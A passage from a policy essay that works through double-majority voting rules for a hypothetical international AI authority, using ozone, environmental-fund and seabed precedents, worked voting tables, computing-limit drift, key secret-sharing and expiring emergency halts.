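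Neither count gives lagging states a majority of their own. All nine founders are rich countries. MacAskill chose them because they share intelligence with one another or are essential to the supply of AI chips. He concedes that the group represents most of the world poorly, but thinks the United States would probably not accept less influence.

No published AI proposal appears to require separate majorities of leading and lagging states, so the idea that they could work for AI is an inference from precedents in ozone, environmental funding and seabed mining.

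### Ten leaders and 140 laggards

Suppose an AI authority has 10 leading and 140 lagging members. The largest leader has 45 percent of the world's AI computing power, the second largest has 20 percent, and the other eight leaders together have 25 percent. The lagging members share the remaining 10 percent. The authority could copy any of the three existing rules.

- **Montreal rule:** A decision needs two thirds of all members and a majority in each bloc.
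- **GEF rule:** A decision needs 60 percent of all members, and its supporters must have 60 percent of all computing power, which replaces contributions.
- **Seabed rule:** The members elect a council with a chamber of four leaders and a chamber of 20 laggards. An ordinary decision needs two thirds of the council and must not have a majority against it in either chamber. If a technical committee recommends a licence, the council can reject it only by two thirds, including a majority in each chamber.

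If every member votes, the blocking minorities are as follows.

| Rule | Votes needed | Fewest leaders that can block | Fewest laggards that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | 100 of 150 members, with 6 leaders and 71 laggards | 5 of 10 | 51 of 140 |
| GEF, by computing power | 90 of 150 members, with 60 percent of computing power | 1, the largest | 61 of 140 |
| Seabed, ordinary decision | 16 of 24 council members | 3 of 4 | 9 of 20 |
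| Seabed, rejecting a recommended licence | 16 of 24, with 3 leaders and 11 laggards | 2 of 4 | 9 of 20 |

Under the Montreal Protocol's voting rule, requiring a separate majority of AI-lagging states would be redundant, as requiring one of developing countries is for ozone. Requiring a majority of AI-leading states would matter, because the lagging states could otherwise pass anything on their own with 40 votes to spare.

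Under the GEF rule, only the largest leader has a veto, because it holds more than 40 percent of the computing power.

Suppose four proposals come up. The largest AI-leading state opposes all of them except a licence for a training run by one of its own companies.

| Proposal | Leaders in favour | Laggards in favour | Montreal | GEF, by computing power | Seabed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten a computing limit | 4 of 10 | 120 of 140 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
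| License a training run | 8 of 10 | 60 of 140 | Fails | Fails | Licence stands |
| Halt a training run in an emergency | 7 of 10 | 130 of 140 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Share benefits with all members | 3 of 10 | 140 of 140 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The Seabed results depend on which leaders sit on the council. In this example, the leaders' chamber splits evenly on the computing limit, favours the licence and the halt by three to one, and opposes sharing by three to one. The laggards' chamber votes in the same proportions as all 140 laggards.

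The limit passes under the Seabed rule because a tie in the leaders' chamber doesn't block an ordinary decision. One more opponent in that chamber would defeat the limit, so an AI-leading state's protection would depend partly on who is elected to four council seats.

The licence stands under the Seabed rule although most laggards oppose it. Even if all 20 laggards and two of the four leaders on the council voted to reject it, the other two leaders could block the rejection. One of those two could be the state that hosts the developer. Under the Montreal rule, any 51 laggards could refuse the licence and every later one until the leaders paid them to stop.

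The emergency halt has wide support, but under the GEF rule the state that hosts the training run can block it alone. To block it under the Montreal rule, the host would need four other leading states, and under the Seabed rule it would need two others on the council. The existing procedures would be too slow anyway, because the Montreal Protocol and the GEF both build in delays of about six months.

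The lagging states cannot make the leaders share benefits under any of the three rules, even when all 140 agree. A faithful copy of the Seabed rule would be stricter than the version in the table. According to Forethought, the real Authority needs consensus to distribute benefits, so any one of the 24 council members could block the proposal.

### Dangers that need no vote

Separate majorities can protect both blocs only if the danger to each comes from the authority's decisions. The leaders' fears are mostly about such decisions, such as limits on their computing power or taxes on their companies, and five of the ten leaders could block these under the Montreal rule.

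Separate majorities could also address the laggards' fear of unfair rules. If the authority proposed to ban all new frontier training but let states keep the models they already had, 51 laggards could refuse to approve the proposal unless it also gave them access to those models.

Separate majorities don't address the lagging states' fear of dangerous AI. If a company in a leading state trains a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, there is no vote for the laggards to block. They need a way to make the authority act, but separate majorities only help them stop it from acting. And if the leading state stays outside the authority, even a successful vote might not stop the training run.

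The laggards' votes would be much more useful if large training runs needed the authority's permission, because 51 laggards could then block approval. But the leaders would be giving up far more than under a rule that only let them block new limits, and some would probably refuse to join.

### Rivals in the same bloc

Separate majorities also depend on shared interests within each bloc. China and the United States might both oppose a tax on computing power, but each might support a rule that mainly restrained the other.

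Suppose the leading bloc consists of the United States and five allies, China and one ally, and two states that side with neither. The American side has six of the bloc's ten votes, a majority. If it proposed inspections aimed mainly at Chinese companies, the requirement for a separate majority of leaders would not protect China. The proposal would still need 94 laggards to reach 100 votes. But even if all 36 of China's partners in WAICO joined the authority and voted with it, China's side would have only 37 of the 51 votes needed to block the proposal.

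The United States would be safer, but only as long as its allies supported it. The leading bloc needs five opponents to block a proposal by itself, so the United States would need four of its five allies to join it. The UN vote on a scientific panel shows that its allies do not always vote with it. But they had little to lose from the panel, and might be more cautious about a limit on American companies whose models they use.

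One answer is to give China and the United States their own separate blocs, in addition to the wider membership. Each would then have a veto, which would make joining much safer for both. But either could use its veto to protect its own dangerous training run, and the lagging states would rely on the two rivals to restrain each other.

The lagging bloc would have divisions too. A state hoping to host data centres might accept risks that a state with no AI industry would not. If all ten leaders supported a proposal, they would need the votes of 90 of the 140 laggards, which they could try to win by offering cheap access to models or computing power. The other 50 could then be outvoted even if they had good reasons to object. The rule protects the laggards from a proposal that most of them dislike, but it doesn't stop the leaders from dividing them.

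### When deadlock helps the leaders

Both blocs would also have to be able to tolerate a failure to agree, which in AI usually means that development continues. Calhoun thought that a shared dread of deadlock would force compromise, but an AI-leading state whose companies are making rapid progress has little reason to dread it.

Deadlock over a computing limit would not even preserve the status quo. According to an estimate used in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. If a limit stays at 10²⁴ operations for *t* years, it will allow models as capable as those that would have needed

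10²⁴ × 3ᵗ

operations when the limit began. After one year, the limit is in effect three times looser, and after three years it is 27 times looser. If methods improve faster than this, so does the drift.

To keep the limit equally strict, the authority would have to cut it by about two thirds every year. Under the Montreal rule, five leaders could block each cut and so steadily weaken the limit without winning a vote to raise it. The 1987 limits on CFCs did not have this problem, because a tonne of a given CFC does the same damage no matter who makes it or when.

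Deadlock could hurt the leaders too. A leader that wanted to slow down might refuse to unless its rivals did the same, so if five others blocked a common limit, it would have to keep racing. The draft treaty's case for a halt rests on the hope that governments would want one if they understood the risk, although it acknowledges that China and the United States were not worried enough in mid-2025. If those two countries became worried enough, they would probably agree on a limit without much help from the voting rule.

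What the leaders are blocking also matters. Five leaders are only 3 percent of the 150 members. Letting them refuse a new tax is much easier to defend than letting them keep a dangerous training run going, so the authority should use different voting rules for different decisions.

### Who restrains the authority

The authority could itself become dangerous, especially if it controlled powerful AI or had the right to inspect every large data centre. A double majority makes it harder for the authority to gain new powers. For example, under the Montreal rule, five leaders or 51 laggards could stop the members from letting its staff read private model code.

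But the rule makes it equally hard to take a power back. Suppose the members let the staff license training runs. Three years later, five leaders and 130 laggards want to take this power back because they think the staff approve too many runs. They have 135 of 150 votes but not a majority of the leaders, so the staff keep the power.

The members also can't vote on everything the staff do. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, a technical body would keep a list of permitted training methods and could pause a training run until it judged the run safe. China and the United States could each veto its decisions. If overturning a decision took a double majority instead, one bloc could keep it in place even if the other had good reason to oppose it. Similarly, when the Seabed Authority's Legal and Technical Commission recommends a plan of work, a small chamber that supports the plan can stop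 the other members from rejecting it.

The rule also doesn't prevent an expansion that both majorities want. According to the draft treaty itself, authoritarian governments could misuse some of its measures, including the tracking of researchers. Governments in both blocs might welcome more surveillance, and the researchers would have no vote. Courts, independent audits and limits in the treaty would protect them better than requiring a second majority of governments.

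If the authority developed AI itself, a member might also seize the model or the data centres and ignore the vote. MacAskill's plan would give every founder's leadership access to switches that could disable the project's data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its models so that nobody could use them without the consent of six of the nine founders.

The invented authority could do the same with a double majority. It could split the key to a model into two numbers, *a* and *b*, such that

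key = *a* + *b*.

Established methods of secret sharing could then divide *a* among the ten leaders so that any six could recover it, and *b* among the 140 laggards so that any 71 could. Neither bloc could decrypt the model alone, because knowing only one number reveals nothing about the key. This would protect the model only until its first use, because whoever handled the decrypted version could copy it, and a later vote would not get the copy back.

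### Raising the threshold among leaders

An authority could protect both China and the United States better by requiring more than a simple majority of leaders. If a decision needed eight of the ten, any three leaders could block it. In the earlier example, the United States would need only two of its five allies to block a decision. China would need its one ally and one of the two neutral states, so its protection would be less secure.

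The cost would be more deadlock. Suppose each leader has an 80 percent chance of supporting a proposal and decides independently of the others. The chance that at least *q* of the ten support it is

P(at least *q*) = Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *q* to 10,

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* leaders out of ten.

| Leaders needed | Leaders that can block | Chance that enough leaders agree |
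|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 97 percent |
| 8 | 3 | 68 percent |
| 10 | 1 | 11 percent |

Real governments influence one another, so these percentages are only illustrations, but they show how quickly a popular proposal can become unlikely to pass. A threshold of eight might be reasonable for taxes or access to private models, which threaten the leaders' property and security, but it would be a poor choice for emergency halts, where a few leaders could endanger everyone else.

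The early rules of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, suggest a way to make deadlock less likely. An important decision initially needed the American votes plus 12.5 percent from other members, so at least one European country had to agree. According to Forethought, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days, and the United States no longer needed European support. The Europeans could delay a decision to argue about it, but not block it forever.

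An AI authority could adopt a similar rule for computing limits. Tightening a limit might require support from eight of ten AI-leading states at first, and from six after 60 days. Three opponents could delay the proposal for those two months while they sought changes, but they would need two more allies to block it permanently. Because a small group could still be outvoted, China and the United States might accept the rule only for modest changes.

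### Choosing what happens without agreement

The authority could choose a different default for each kind of decision. It could start from the four risk tiers that Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed. Models with negligible risk would need no international permission, and those with manageable risk would need a licence. Riskier models would be confined to an international laboratory, and nobody could develop the most dangerous ones until adequate safeguards existed.

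The authority could protect companies from hostile governments by using a reversed vote for the licensed models. It could exclude an applicant's own government from the vote, as the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention did for some mining applications, so that the government could not help save the licence. An odd number of seats in the leaders' chamber would also reduce the chance of a tie saving a licence.

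Training runs for the riskiest models would be prohibited by default, and a developer would need the support of both blocs to proceed. Lagging states could then block the kind of AI that most threatened them, while leading states could still run ordinary businesses without asking 140 other governments. Much would depend on who assigned models to tiers, because if five leaders could stop the experts from moving a model into a stricter tier, they could avoid the stricter rule.

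Computing limits could tighten automatically, by about two thirds a year, unless both blocs voted to stop the tightening. The first scheduled cut in CFCs under the 1987 Montreal Protocol worked similarly. An automatic cut would give lagging states a useful default, but leading states would have to accept it when they joined. They would probably do so only if they too feared an uncontrolled race, or if the schedule exempted models that had passed safety tests.

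Benefit sharing needs a formula that stays in force without a new vote each year, because if the leaders had to approve every payment, five of them could block the money. The treaty could set the formula, such as a fixed share of licence fees, and both blocs would have to agree to raise or cut that share. A leader could still refuse to pay, so the authority might collect the fee before issuing a licence.

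### Emergency measures that expire

A vote by 150 governments would be too slow for an emergency halt. In the draft superintelligence treaty, the technical body's Director-General could tighten computing limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it.

The hypothetical authority could do the same for halts. Its head could stop a training run at once, but the halt would end after 30 days unless both blocs confirmed it. Lagging states would get immediate protection, leading states could prevent an unjustified halt from being extended, and all members would have a month to examine the evidence.

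But five leading states could still let the halt lapse while the danger remained. If the halt instead lasted until both blocs lifted it, 51 lagging states could keep a safe project closed for years. As a compromise, the authority could let either bloc extend the halt once, for another 30 days, and require both blocs to agree to any further extension. It would also have to stop its head from announcing the same halt again on the day it expired, perhaps by requiring new evidence.

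Even a 30-day halt could set a leading state back if its rival kept training. The draft treaty partly addresses this by letting the technical body pause a whole class of training runs as well as a single run. If the authority halted every run that used the same risky method, no leading state would gain a month on the others, and each would have less reason to gather the five votes needed to end the halt.
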